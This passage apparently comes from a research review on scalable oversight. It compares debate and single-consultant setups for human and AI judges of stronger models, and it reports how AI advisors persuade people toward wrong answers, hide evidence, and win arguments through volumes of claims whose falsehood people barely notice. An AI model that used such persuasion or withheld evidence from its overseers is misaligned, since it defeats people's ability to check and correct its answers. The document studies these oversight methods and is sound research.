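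Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The small drop under consultancy is the net result of two large, opposing changes, which can be calculated from the published results.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

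A lone consultant shifted judges toward wrong answers about as much as toward right ones. If the consultant's position is treated as advice, judges rejected 37% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice, a d' of about 0.7. These figures are close to those from Recchia and colleagues' first study, which used a different model and different subjects.

Consultancy also made some judges more confident in their mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by about 20 points after consultancy, twice as much as after a debate.

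A more recent experiment used a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded some research and then lost interest.

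Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate result is weaker than it first looks. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had unusual room to improve, and its final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Final accuracy was about nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, but chance could easily produce that gap with so few people. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

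Combining judges' answers helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes from artificial groups of three judges, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final accuracy to 65%. People who had read a debate gained nothing further from discussing it with each other.

### Evidence that a contrarian can't supply

In the debate about supersonic flights, one debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, had entered commercial service in 1976. The false statement relied on the assumption that nobody had built a workable supersonic airliner. A judge who had practised dissent but had never heard of Concorde could have asked how anyone knew that such flights weren't viable, but couldn't have supplied this fact to help answer the question.

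Several results suggest that debate works mainly by giving judges facts of this kind. Carro and colleagues recount that debate has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but that its results are inconsistent when the debaters and the judge have the same information. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI raters judged that conflicting evidence was the most common means of persuasion. It appeared in about two-thirds of debates, compared with roughly half of consultancies. A single advisor can also hide the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that this caused many of the judges' errors in a 2023 experiment with human consultants.

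The clearest test used AI models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and another criticise the solution, while a weaker model judged whether it was right. Unlike a devil's advocate, who has to object, the critic could agree with the solution, so the fact that it objected was evidence of an error.

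Adding the critic improved judges' sensitivity in three of the five combinations of models tested. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference because it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges in those combinations also checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to rely on. Where the critic helped, nearly all of the benefit came from its first objection rather than from further rounds of argument.

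If human oversight works the same way, training a non-expert to object will add little, because the critic and the judge are the same person and know the same things. But five combinations of AI models provide little evidence about people, and Carro and colleagues found that humans gained from debates that didn't help most of the study's AI judges.

Some non-experts can also find the evidence for themselves. Two of the ten people who researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI got about 90% of them right. Recchia and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o their skill by training it on records of their searches, but this didn't make the model more accurate. A course in dissent could still be useful if it taught people to search as well as those two did, but somebody would first have to work out what they did differently.

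### When the advisor is usually right

How often the AI is right directly affects a judge's accuracy in open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to defend, but not in debate, where one debater always defends the right answer. At the acceptance and rejection rates above, Rahman and colleagues' judges would have been more accurate with open consultancy than with debate once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer from a 95% accurate advisor would be 25 percentage points more accurate than a judge who was right 70% of the time.

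Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges of a modern frontier model did better with another method than with open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' later experiment doesn't fill this gap, because they too assigned the consultant's answer.

Debate could still help an overseer decide which answers to check further. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time and a judge who reads a debate picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever side the advisor favours. When the judge disagrees with the advisor, the chance that the advisor is wrong rises from 5% to about 11%. That is far too low to justify rejecting the answer, but may be high enough to justify asking an expert.

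An organisation could narrow the search further by sending an expert only the cases where a judge confidently disagrees with the advisor. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of judgments by people who read debates were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. The organisation would have to keep judges from learning which answer the advisor preferred, or they might lean towards that answer before the debate began.

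### When the advisor argues better than people do

A more capable advisor may also argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate when the consultant was wrong half the time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports similar results from a quiz with prizes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded quiz takers more often than did human persuaders, who also had an incentive to succeed. Quiz takers became more accurate when Claude argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

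Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well humans and several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could change people's opinions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

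Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They learned to make about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly.

The AI seems to have won mainly through volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could barely detect false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

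These conversations were about political opinions, which have no right answers, so they can't show how often an overseer would accept a wrong one. The effects faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this does little to help oversight because an overseer usually has to decide the same day.

An overseer who tests an answer by arguing with the advisor will therefore usually lose, and will learn little from losing. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If an advisor with those success rates is right 95% of the time, being persuaded by it should raise someone's confidence in its answer only from 95% to 96%.

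Knowing the subject offers some protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. An organisation could also limit how much the advisor writes. At five minutes a claim, checking 37 claims would take about three hours and checking 12 would take one. But none of these experiments tested whether people catch more errors in shorter answers, and a short answer might leave out the claim that would have revealed the error.
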